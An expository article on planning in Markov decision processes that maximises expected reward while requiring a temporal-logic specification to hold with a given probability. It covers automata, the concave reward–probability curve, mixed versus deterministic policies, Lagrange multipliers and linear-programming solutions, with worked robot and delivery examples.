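# The trade-off between expected reward and the required probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification

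## Decision processes, temporal-logic specifications and the constrained problem

In planning under uncertainty, a designer may want an agent to earn as much reward as possible on average while following a formal rule, such as never entering a hazard zone, with at least a given probability. The rule is the specification, and the minimum probability is the required probability. Raising the required probability never adds acceptable behaviours, so the best achievable average reward stays the same or falls.

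The problem combines the theory of maximising reward over time, from operations research and reinforcement learning, with the logic for stating rules, from formal verification. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the earliest verification work on systems with random behaviour dates from the 1980s, and the field later shifted, most clearly in robotics, from checking a finished system to computing a controller that meets its specification by construction. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) was an early paper to combine rules with reward. It minimised an expected cost while requiring the specification to be satisfied with probability one.

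### Decision processes, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process models repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), a robot moves on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4.

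A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps everything observed so far to a probability distribution over actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. A mixed policy picks one of several deterministic policies at random before the process starts and then sticks to it. Following a policy produces a run, which is the sequence of states and actions that occurs. The policy and the transition probabilities determine how likely each run is.

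There are three common ways to add up the reward rₜ received at each step t:

- The total over a fixed number of steps H is E[Σ rₜ], with t going from 0 to H − 1.
- The discounted reward is E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] over an endless run, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
- The long-run average is the limit of the expected total over T steps divided by T, as T grows.

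A single early loss has no effect on the long-run average reward. Discounting instead gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 has less than one hundredth of the weight of a reward at the start. A specification does not discount later steps. Entering the hazard zone at step 500 violates "never enter the hazard zone" as much as entering it at step 5, so the reward and the specification may be sensitive to quite different parts of the same run.

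### Writing requirements as formulas

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for rules about the order and recurrence of events. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, plain facts such as "hazard" or "inspected" that are true or false in each state. A labelling function L lists the propositions that hold in each state, so every run yields a sequence of labels, and a formula is either true or false of that sequence. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→), the logic has four main temporal operators:

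- X φ (next): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later step.

"Until" and "next" suffice to define the rest, since F φ is shorthand for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F¬φ.

For a warehouse robot, "always avoid hazards" is written as G ¬hazard and "eventually inspect" as F inspected. "Visit a before b" is ambiguous. The formula F(a ∧ F b) requires the robot to visit a and, at the same time or later, b. The formula ¬b U a requires it to stay away from b until it reaches a. A robot that visits b, then a, then b again satisfies only the first formula, while one that visits a and never b satisfies only the second. A designer who wants both visits, with no visit to b before a, can write (¬b U a) ∧ F b.

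Standard LTL applies to infinite runs. For tasks that end, there is a finite-run version called LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi studied in detail in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax is the same, but "eventually" means by the last step and "always" means through the last step. "Next" needs a convention for the last step, since no step follows it. De Giacomo and Vardi use a strong next, which is false at the last step. *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL* (2026) includes both the strong next and a weak next, which is automatically true there.

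Some formulas have a different meaning on finite runs. On an endless run, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, G F φ and F G φ both mean that φ holds at the last step. A conditional rule such as G(low_battery → F charging), "whenever the battery is low, reach a charger afterwards", keeps a useful meaning. But a robot whose battery runs low shortly before the end of its shift violates the rule unless it reaches a charger in time, which the designer may not have intended.

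Three classes of formula come up repeatedly, and they differ in when an observer can tell whether the formula holds. A safety formula, such as G ¬hazard, forbids something, and a violation is final as soon as it happens. A reachability formula, such as F inspected, requires something to happen at least once, and satisfaction is final as soon as it does (logicians often call this class "guarantee"). A recurrence formula, such as G F charging on an endless run, requires something to happen infinitely often, so no finite part of the run can settle it. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) makes the distinction exact by testing the prefixes of a run against a finite-run formula. Every prefix must pass for a safety property, at least one for a guarantee property, and infinitely many for a recurrence property. Real requirements often combine classes. For example, G ¬hazard ∧ F inspected combines a prohibition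 that the robot can violate at any time with a task that it must complete.

### From formula to automaton to product model

To plan with a specification, an algorithm must track the current run's progress toward satisfying it, which it can do with a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function τ that gives the next automaton state from the current one and the label just read. A run satisfies the specification if the automaton is in an accepting state after reading the run's last label. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind.

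The automaton for G ¬hazard needs only two states, "clear" and "violated". It starts in "clear", the accepting state, and stays there as long as the labels it reads do not contain "hazard". The first label containing "hazard" sends it to "violated", and no label leads back. Suppose the robot passes through four cells, of which only the third is hazardous. After each label in turn, the automaton is in "clear", "clear", "violated" and "violated", so the run fails. Three states are enough for F(a ∧ F b): waiting for a, waiting for b, and done.

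Automata can become large. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that the complexity of checking a decision process against a general LTL formula is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but only polynomial in the size of the process. Infinite runs also need a different acceptance condition, because they have no last step at which to inspect the automaton.

Each state of the product model is a pair (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q, so combining the six-cell grid with the two-state automaton gives twelve states. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) defines the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a as P(s, a, s′) if q′ = τ(q, L(s)), and zero otherwise. The product model keeps the environment's transition probabilities and rewards,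 while q and the label L(s) determine the next automaton state.

They then add another reward, which is 1 at the end of the run if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Its expected value equals the satisfaction probability, the probability under the given policy that a run satisfies the specification. The main use of the construction is to turn a statement about whole runs, which can't be checked from any single state of the original process, into an ordinary expected reward in a somewhat larger process.

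Stationary policies are enough for discounted or long-run average reward alone in the standard setting, as *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) notes. They are generally not enough when there is also a specification, as *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) points out for LTL. For example, a robot at a junction between a and b has to remember whether it has already been to a. The product model includes this memory in the state, so a policy that depends only on the current pair (s, q) can use it.

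Once the automaton for G ¬hazard enters its "violated" state, it stays there whatever the robot does later. A robot that maximises reward subject only to this specification then has no reason to avoid further hazards.

### The constrained problem

Write R for the reward accumulated under whichever of the three measures applies, φ for the specification and p for the required probability. The problem is then:

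maximise E^π[R] over policies π, subject to Pr^π(φ) ≥ p.

Many papers write the required probability p as 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability, so p = 0.95 is equivalent to δ = 0.05. Kalagarla and colleagues state the problem in this form for LTLf specifications and allow mixed policies. In the product model, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, where the policy must maximise one expected quantity while keeping others within limits. Linear programming can solve it when the model is small and its probabilities are known. Solving it for every p gives a function V(p), the highest expected reward possible at each required probability.

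The problem may have no solution. If the only route to the inspection point follows a ledge where the robot slips into the hazard zone one time in twenty, no policy can both inspect and avoid hazards with probability 0.97. The required probability is also calculated from the start of a run, over all the runs the policy could produce. With p = 0.95, up to one run in twenty may fail on average, and the formula does not limit how much harm a failed run does.

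Much work on temporal logic in reinforcement learning has no separate reward. In the benchmark *SpecRLBench* (2026), for example, an optimal policy is one that maximises the satisfaction probability. The constrained problem requires only a given satisfaction probability, which can be below the maximum, and maximises expected reward among the policies that meet this requirement.

### Why not a single reward?

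An alternative to constraining the probability of satisfaction is to add a bonus for satisfying the specification and maximise the sum. Suppose a robot has two routes. The short one earns 10 and satisfies the specification with probability 0.90, and the long one earns 6 and satisfies it with probability 0.99. With a bonus of w for satisfaction, the short route scores 10 + 0.90w and the long one 6 + 0.99w, so the short route scores higher if w is below about 44.4 and the long route scores higher above that. If the designer needs a probability of 0.95, the short route is not reliable enough, and the long route is more reliable than necessary and earns 4 less. A mixed policy that takes the long route with probability 5/9 reaches 0.95 exactly and earns about 7.8. However, no bonus makes it the only optimal policy, since at the break-even bonus it ties with every other mixture of the two routes.

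Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. They argue that a weight sets a rate of exchange, and the level reached is a by-product. Finding a weight that gives the intended level takes trial and error. In their example, a bisection search needed seven training runs to make a neural network at least 50% sparse. Their point about accountability seems at least as important here. Lowering a weight has the same effect as lowering a stated limit from 0.99 to 0.95, but it can pass for routine tuning, whereas the new limit is a visible change to the requirement. Their strongest mathematical objection, that sometimes no weight recovers the constrained solution, has less force in this setting because a suitable weight exists where mixed policies are available, although it may leave a tie,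 as with the two routes.

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) ran the same heating and cooling controller with the comfort band as either a hard constraint or a weighted penalty. The weight that performed best on 30 training scenarios beat the constraint there by 0.2%. On 48 unseen buildings the same weight was 3.9% worse than the constraint, and in Phoenix it was 11.6% worse, because the cost of keeping rooms comfortable differs between buildings and climates. A much larger weight matched the constraint everywhere. This doesn't work when the required probability is below one, because a very large weight pushes the agent past the level the designer asked for and towards the highest satisfaction probability it can reach. The experiment used temperature limits at each step in a simulator, so it is evidence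 about how badly weights transfer, but only indirect evidence about temporal logic.

A reward that measures the margin by which a run satisfies a temporal-logic formula can favor the wrong policy for a designer who wants certainty, even when the formula is correct. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that usually satisfies the specification by a wide margin but sometimes violates it can outscore a policy that always satisfies it by a narrow one.

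Weights can still be appropriate. Ramirez and colleagues accept them for soft preferences, and Chen and colleagues found the penalty up to 28% better than the hard constraint when the evaluation valued comfort at less than it cost to provide. The case for separating the specification from the reward applies when the specification is hard, meaning that the designer imposes it as a constraint and does not trade it against reward. Even then, an algorithm can use weights internally. The method of Kalagarla and colleagues solves a series of problems with a weighted reward and adjusts the weight after each one according to how far the satisfaction probability is from 1 − δ, while the required probability stays fixed.

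## The best expected reward at each required probability

The reward–probability curve V gives the highest expected reward available at each required probability p:

V(p) = sup { E^π[R] : Pr^π(φ) ≥ p }.

The supremum, written "sup", is the highest expected reward that policies meeting the requirement can reach or come arbitrarily close to. In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call computing such a value a numerical query. The query returns ⊥ when no policy meets the requirement.

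An example with invented numbers shows how V behaves. A delivery robot has three routes, and its specification is to deliver a parcel without ever entering a hazard zone.

| Route | Satisfaction probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 10 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 8 |
| Safe | 0.99 | 6 |

The robot makes no further choices after setting off, so these routes are its only deterministic policies.

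### Flat at first, then steeper and steeper

For any required probability up to 0.80, V(p) = 10. The robot would take the fast route even without a specification, and that route meets the requirement. In general, the curve stays flat up to the satisfaction probability of the reward-optimal policy. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the flat part ends at the highest satisfaction probability among them. The curve never rises, because every policy that satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.95 also satisfies it with probability at least 0.90.

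Suppose the designer requires 0.90. The fast route falls short and the middle route does better than necessary, but a mixed policy can meet the requirement exactly. Before setting off, the robot draws the fast route with probability 1/3 and the middle route with probability 2/3:

- satisfaction probability: 1/3 × 0.80 + 2/3 × 0.95 = 0.90
- expected reward: 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 8 = 8.67

When the required probability is 0.97, the robot chooses the middle or safe route with equal probability and earns an expected reward of 7. It could also reach 0.90 by choosing randomly between the fast and safe routes, but its expected reward would be only 7.89.

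The same averaging works in any decision process, and it makes V concave, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above it. Take one policy that earns V(p₁) with a satisfaction probability of at least p₁, and another that earns V(p₂) with at least p₂. (Where no policy attains the supremum, policies that come close to it will do.) A mixed policy that draws the former with probability θ and the latter with probability 1 − θ satisfies the specification with probability at least θp₁ + (1 − θ)p₂. The best policy at that requirement earns at least as much as this one, so

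V(θp₁ + (1 − θ)p₂) ≥ θV(p₁) + (1 − θ)V(p₂).

The proof relies only on reward and satisfaction both being averages over runs. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) mixes policies in the same way to trade one satisfaction probability against another. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses costs instead of rewards. The lowest expected cost rises with the required level of safety and is convex, so its curve is V turned upside down.

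A mixed policy needs at most two deterministic policies to reach any point on the curve. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove more generally that K constraints require at most K + 1 deterministic policies. A robot with two specifications, each with its own required probability, might therefore have to choose at random among three policies.

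| Required probability | Best mixed policy | V(p) | Best single route | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | fast | 10 | fast | 10 |
| 0.90 | 1/3 fast, 2/3 middle | 8.67 | middle | 8 |
| 0.95 | middle | 8 | middle | 8 |
| 0.97 | 1/2 middle, 1/2 safe | 7 | safe | 6 |
| 0.99 | safe | 6 | safe | 6 |
| above 0.99 | none | no value | none | no value |

The curve ends at 0.99, the highest satisfaction probability of any single route. A mixed policy cannot exceed this because its satisfaction probability is an average over the routes it draws from. To reach 0.995, a designer would have to weaken the formula or change the robot or its surroundings.

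The downward slope of V is the expected reward lost per unit increase in the required probability. Raising the requirement from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the robot's best expected reward by 2 units, or about 0.13 per percentage point. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the reward by another 2 units, or 0.50 per point. Because V is concave, this rate never decreases as the requirement rises. V has a corner at 0.95, where relaxing the requirement by one point gains about 0.13 units of reward and tightening it by one point loses 0.50.

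The reward lost per unit of risk reduction rises here because risk is counted in percentage points. Switching from the fast route to the middle one loses 2 units of reward and cuts failures from 20 in 100 to 5, a factor of four. Switching from the middle route to the safe one loses another 2 units and cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1, a factor of five. Measured by these factors, the second switch reduces risk slightly more for the same loss of reward.

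Concavity is also useful when most of the curve is unknown. If we know only that V(0.80) = 10 and V(0.95) = 8, then V(0.90) must be at least 8.67, because the curve cannot pass below the straight line between the two points. Nor can it rise above the extension of that line, so V(0.99) is at most 7.47. The actual value is 6, so this upper bound is loose.

Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, work out a similar curve for a robot that has to travel five units of distance. Each move takes one unit of time. A fast move covers two units of distance and causes a breakdown with probability 0.3, while a slow move covers one unit and causes a breakdown with probability 0.05. Reaching the goal counts as success even if the robot breaks down on its last move. The robot starts with a budget of five time units, and the reward is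 the time left at the end. Their formulas and probabilities give three corners:

| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.49 | 2.81 |
| Fast on the first and last moves | 0.665 | 2.64 |
| Fast on the last move only | 0.857 | 1.29 |

Each percentage point added to the required probability worsens the expected reward by 0.01 time units between the first two corners and by 0.07 between the last two. To reach a satisfaction probability of about 0.74, the method randomly picks the most cautious policy with probability 0.4 and the middle one otherwise.

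The reward in this example counts unused time even when a run breaks down. An all-fast run that reaches the goal takes three moves and leaves 2 time units, but the all-fast policy averages 2.81 because runs that break down early leave more time unused. Part of the measured drop in expected reward as the required probability rises is therefore lost reward for failing quickly. A designer who values only the time left after a successful arrival should define the reward that way, which would change the curve.

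### Allowing only one route

If the robot must commit to a single route, V becomes a step function, equal to 10 for requirements up to 0.80, then 8 up to 0.95, and then 6 up to 0.99. The robot earns 8 at a requirement of 0.90 and 6 at 0.97, compared with 8.67 and 7 when it can mix routes. The slope is no longer a useful measure of how much reward is lost by raising the requirement, because it is zero on every step, yet raising the requirement from 0.95 to 0.951 reduces the reward by 2 units.

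*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that randomised policies are strictly more powerful than deterministic ones when the probability of failure is bounded. The size of the advantage varies a great deal. Ono and colleagues planned a path past obstacles with a collision risk of at most 2%. One policy had an expected path length of 98.7 but a risk of 2.28%. The best single policy within the limit had a risk of 0.64% and an expected length of 130.8. Choosing at random between them, with an 83% chance of using the first, brought the risk to exactly 2% and the expected length to 104.2. But when Ono and colleagues generated 200 random obstacle courses for another version of the planner, mixing helped in only 37, often only slightly. The gain is largest when a high-reward policy narrowly misses the requirement. At a required probability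 of 0.81, the delivery robot earns 9.87 with mixing and 8 without.

Memory can make the steps of the staircase smaller. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike may delay. With memory, a deterministic policy can try the train once or twice before switching to the bicycle, which gives a different probability of arriving on time and a different average travel time from always waiting for the train. Even with memory, no deterministic policy gets the commuter to work on time with probability above 0.90 and in less than 27 time units on average, but a mixture of "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

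Deterministic policies sometimes achieve more with memory than without it. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives a process with two targets. Deterministic policies without memory reach the targets with probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7), but a deterministic policy that acts differently on its first visit to one state than on later visits achieves (1, 0.8).

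Randomness still has practical drawbacks. Delgrange and colleagues point out that it makes behaviour harder to reproduce and therefore to debug, that people often dislike it in medical applications, and that copies of a product should all have the same design. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel.

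The lane changes are a problem only if the car randomises as it drives. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) separates policies that sample an action at every step from mixed policies, which draw only once. Each type can reproduce the behaviour of the other, by a result known as Kuhn's theorem, which Main and Randour use. A car that chooses its whole plan before departure can therefore match the averages of one that randomises on the road, without wavering between lanes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that limits how much randomising is needed on the road. For problems with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Neither approach addresses the empty fuel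 tank, which results from limiting only an average.

Ruling out randomness also makes the problem harder to solve. Delgrange and colleagues show that deciding whether a deterministic policy without memory can meet two given targets is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With randomness and memory allowed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. Their test models often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic policies without memory, too many to list, but an integer-programming method still approximated the curve for models with tens of thousands of states. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives a polynomial-time approximation for a broad class of constraints.

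### A requirement met only on average

With a requirement of 0.90, the delivery robot sends one parcel in three by a fast route that succeeds only 80% of the time. Those parcels account for two thirds of all expected failures. A customer who learns that a parcel is going by the fast route could reasonably say that the requirement is not being met for that parcel.

Ono and colleagues face the same objection in planning a spacecraft landing on Mars with a 0.1% limit on the probability of failure. To shorten the expected drive to two scientific targets after landing, their mixed policy randomly chooses a plan with a 0.016% risk 84.9% of the time and one with a 0.574% risk otherwise. They concede that someone who knows the result of the draw before the landing may find that the chosen plan violates the limit.

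The first of their two replies is to imagine 1,000 vehicles, of which 999 must land safely. Sending 849 to one site and 151 to the other meets that target on average at the lowest total cost. This argument is convincing when a single operator bears all the losses and cares only about their total. Even then, the target is met only on average. If failures are independent, the fleet would lose two or more vehicles about a quarter of the time.

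They also reply that an observer who does not know the result of the draw still faces a risk within the limit. That is correct as probability theory but a weak answer to the customer, because keeping the result secret does not make the fast route safer and the designer could have avoided the draw.

A better defence is that deterministic policies also meet their requirements only on average. Suppose the middle route succeeds with probability 0.99 in dry weather and 0.79 in wet weather, and that four days in five are dry. Its overall satisfaction probability is 0.95, but on a wet day anyone who checks the weather knows that the probability is only 0.79. Every required probability averages over some source of variation. Unlike the weather, the draw between routes is a source that the designer creates and can remove.

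The disagreement is therefore about what the designer wants p to limit. If p limits the failure rate over many similar deliveries, a mixed policy is legitimate and earns more. If p must hold for each delivery, given everything the robot knows when it sets off, every route it might draw must meet the requirement by itself, and the staircase is the right curve. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes a related point about budgets that must hold at every step. Mixing a violating action with a safe one brings the average at that step within budget, but the next step violates the budget whenever the agent plays the violating action, so randomising doesn't help. When the constraint applies only to the average, the same mixture can be strictly better than any single action.

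Banning the draw does not remove all the uncomfortable behaviour, because a deterministic policy can also exploit the failures that the requirement allows. Schmid and colleagues describe such optimal policies as potentially "controversial". In one example, a fishery maximises its catch over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above a minimum throughout with a probability of at least 0.75. Under their policy, the fishery tries to catch whatever remains when the stock is already at high risk of collapse. It brings in 130.13 units of fish, compared with 121.69 under a method that applies a penalty at every step below the minimum. Schmid and colleagues conclude that the formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state many times and in which the constraint no longer matters once it has been violated. A collapsed fishery does not restart, so this example seems a poor fit for the formulation.

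### The slope as a penalty weight

The method of Lagrange multipliers moves the requirement into the objective and gives it a weight w:

L(w) = max over π of { E^π[R] + w (Pr^π(φ) − p) }, with w ≥ 0.

L(w) is never below V(p), because any policy that meets the requirement has a second term of zero or more. Every weight thus gives an upper bound on the achievable reward. For the delivery robot at p = 0.90:

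- With w = 10, the fast route scores highest and the bound is 10 − 10 × 0.10 = 9.00.
- With w = 30, the middle route scores highest and the bound is 8 + 30 × 0.05 = 9.50.
- With w = 13.3, the two routes tie and the bound is 8.67, which equals V(0.90).

The Lagrange multiplier is the weight w that gives the lowest bound. It equals the rate at which the best expected reward falls as the required probability rises, which is here 13.3 per unit of probability, or 0.13 per percentage point. On a graph of reward against satisfaction probability, policies with the same weighted score lie on a line of slope −w. Maximising the score means moving this line up to the last point where it touches the curve, and the curve has the same slope at that point. At the corner, p = 0.95, any weight from 13.3 to 50 is a multiplier, because the lines with the corresponding slopes all touch the curve there.

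This also shows why a designer cannot set the satisfaction probability just by tuning a penalty. Penalty weights below 13.3 select the fast route, weights between 13.3 and 50 the middle route, and weights above 50 the safe route. A designer who wants 0.90 gets 0.80 with a weight of 13 and 0.95 with any weight from 14 to 49. At the exact break-even weight between the fast and middle routes, the mixture that gives 0.90 only ties with the others, so the designer has to use the required probability to work out the odds, which are one third fast and two thirds middle.

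The difficulty is less severe when the curve bends smoothly. Schmid and colleagues note that if their curve is strictly convex, the right multiplier selects a single deterministic policy that meets the requirement without mixing. In a model with very many policies, the straight segments may be short, so tuning a weight can bring the satisfaction probability close to any required value.

Weights work less well when the designer allows only one route. Suppose the robot gains a fourth route with a satisfaction probability of 0.90 and a reward of 8.4. At a requirement of 0.90, it is the best single route, since the middle route earns only 8. But trying every weight will not find it, because it lies below the line between the fast and middle routes. At a weight of 13.3 it scores 20.4, while both of those routes score 20.67, and at any other weight at least one of them beats it by a wider margin.

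The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the expected reward of the best permitted policy. With the original three routes and no mixing, the gap at 0.90 is 8.67 − 8 = 0.67. Ono and colleagues prove that this gap always equals the expected reward gained by mixing.

The penalty also has to apply to failed runs rather than to unsafe steps. The multiplier in L(w) penalizes a failed run once, however long the failure lasts. Schmid and colleagues compare this with a penalty of w for each step spent outside the safe region, using two policies of equal cost over three steps. One leaves the safe region on the first step with probability 0.1 and does not return. The other leaves it on the last step with probability 0.2. Their expected penalties are 0.3w and 0.2w, so the second policy has the lower penalty for every positive w even though it fails twice as often, and increasing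 w only widens the gap.

In some models, even a correctly defined penalty cannot reach the end of the curve. Main and Randour construct a process with two discounted rewards in which the curve's slope grows without limit as the second reward approaches its maximum of 2. The best policy that attains this maximum has a first reward of 1, but no finite weight favours it over all the others. Their second reward is not a satisfaction probability, so the example shows only that a curve can have this shape. Schmid and colleagues describe a similar case for the probability of staying safe, in which policies can come arbitrarily close to a required level, but attaining it means accepting a lower reward. A large weight still comes close, because by their bound the shortfall from the highest achievable probability is at most the remaining difference in reward divided by the weight. If at most 4 units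 of reward are at stake, a weight of 400 leaves a shortfall of no more than 0.01. The delivery robot has only three routes and does not have this problem, since any weight above 50 selects the safe one.

### When there is nothing to trade

Schmid and colleagues recommend checking the two ends of the curve before solving the constrained problem. One calculation finds the policy with the lowest cost, or here the highest reward, and its satisfaction probability. The other finds the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve. For the delivery robot, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.99. A requirement of 0.80 or less does not reduce the best reward, and its multiplier is zero. Only requirements between the two values involve a trade-off, since no policy can meet a requirement above 0.99.

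Ties can make this check misleading. If another route also earned 10 but had a satisfaction probability of 0.88, a program that maximised only reward might return either one. If it returned the original route, the trade-off would appear to start at 0.80, even though any requirement up to 0.88 can be met without losing reward. Similarly, a program that maximises only the satisfaction probability might return a route that earns less than another with the same probability. A small positive weight on satisfaction helps with the first problem and reduces the reward by at most the weight times the resulting increase in satisfaction probability.

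The two ends coincide when one policy achieves both the highest expected reward and the highest satisfaction probability. The curve is then flat, because no feasible requirement lowers the best expected reward. This happens, for example, when the robot earns a fixed fee for every run that satisfies the specification and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is the fee multiplied by the satisfaction probability, so the same policy maximises both. It also happens when every policy has the same satisfaction probability, as when the only hazard is a random fault that is equally likely on every route. In such cases, runs may still often violate the specification, but accepting a lower expected reward would not make violations less likely.

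A curve can also look flat because the expected total reward is infinite. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that makes one irreversible choice at the start. One branch satisfies the specification and earns nothing, while the other violates it and earns 1 at every step forever. A policy that takes the second branch with probability one in a million satisfies the specification with probability 0.999999 and has infinite expected total reward. V(p) is therefore infinite for every p below 1 and zero at p = 1. Forejt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the expected total reward to be finite under every policy that meets the probability requirements. A fixed number of steps or a discount factor below 1 also keeps the total finite, as long as the reward at each step is bounded.

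## Computing the curve when the model is known

A designer who knows every transition probability can compute V(p) with a linear programme, which maximises a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The standard choice of unknowns is how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's action probabilities are a poor choice because the probability of a run is a product of many of them, which is not linear.

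### A linear programme for a fixed number of steps

Let x = (s, q) be a state of the product model, and let yₜ(x, a) be the probability that at step t the run is in x and the agent takes action a. These numbers together are the policy's occupancy measure. Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, write out the programme for a finite-run specification and a run of H steps. In the notation used here, it is:

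maximise Σ rₜ(x, a) yₜ(x, a), summed over all x, all a and t = 0, …, H − 1, subject to

- yₜ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every x, a and t
- Σₐ y₀(x, a) = 1 if x is the starting state, and 0 otherwise
- Σₐ yₜ(x, a) = Σ P(x′, a′, x) yₜ₋₁(x′, a′), summed over all x′ and a′, for every x and t = 1, …, H
- Σ y_H(x, a) ≥ p, summed over all a and all x whose automaton state is accepting.

The equations are flow constraints, which require the probability of being in x at step t to equal the total probability of arriving there from step t − 1. A set of numbers satisfies them exactly when some policy produces it.

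The last line enforces the required probability. Its left-hand side is the expected value of a reward of 1 for ending in an accepting automaton state. A run earns this reward at an extra step, H, because the automaton reads a state's label as the run leaves that state. The automaton is deterministic, so each run of the original process corresponds to exactly one run of the product model, with the same probability. That run earns 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is the satisfaction probability.

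To read a policy off the solution, divide each number by the total for its state and step:

πₜ(a | x) = yₜ(x, a) / Σ_b yₜ(x, b).

If the total is zero, the run never reaches x at step t, so the policy can take any action there. The policy depends on the step as well as the state and may randomise.

Suppose a robot has to make two trips. On each trip, a shortcut earns 5 and leads into a hazard zone with probability 0.1, while a detour earns 3 and is always safe. The robot can carry on after entering the zone. The specification is G ¬hazard and the required probability is 0.95. Let u be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut on the first trip, and v the probability that it reaches the second trip without a violation and takes the shortcut then. After a violation it has nothing left to protect, so it always takes the shortcut. The flow constraints leave a small problem:

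maximise 6 + 2.2u + 2v, subject to 0.1u + 0.1v ≤ 0.05.

The solution is u = 0.5 and v = 0, with an expected reward of 7.1. The robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour on the first trip, then takes the detour on the second unless it has already entered the zone. Taking the risk on the first trip earns slightly more reward because a robot that has already violated the specification can take the second shortcut as well.

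A solver also returns the Lagrange multiplier of the last constraint, which is the rate at which the maximum expected reward falls as the required probability rises. Here it is 22 per unit of probability, or 0.22 per percentage point.

This robot's curve has corners at satisfaction probabilities of 0.81, 0.90 and 1, with expected rewards of 10, 8.2 and 6. Moving from one corner to the next changes what the robot does in a single situation. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for long-run average costs: each corner is a deterministic policy, and adjacent corners differ in exactly one state. (The Pareto front, or Pareto curve, consists of the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.)

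The number of unknowns is the number of product states times the number of actions times H + 1. A six-cell grid with a two-state automaton, four actions and 20 steps has 12 × 4 × 21 = 1,008 unknowns. If the run has no step limit, one number y(x, a) can replace the series. It is then the expected number of times the agent takes a in x, which can exceed 1 or even be infinite. In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt and colleagues therefore check that the relevant expected rewards are finite and remove actions that no admissible policy would use before solving the programme.

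One of their examples is a machine that must finish two jobs with probability one. A fast attempt takes 1 time unit and 20 units of energy, and fails with probability 0.1, after which the machine tries again. A slow attempt takes 3 time units and 10 units of energy and never fails. With expected energy limited to 30 units, the shortest expected time is 49/11 (about 4.45) time units. To achieve this, the machine chooses a fast attempt with probability 5/6 each time it tries the first job, and always chooses a slow attempt for the second.

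### Several specifications at once

A designer may have several specifications φ₁, …, φₖ and require each φᵢ to hold with probability at least rᵢ. Etessami and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether one policy can meet all of these requirements and constructs such a policy if it exists. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the decision process. It combines the process with an automaton for every specification, turns each specification into the task of reaching certain target states, and solves a linear programme whose variables are expected numbers of visits.

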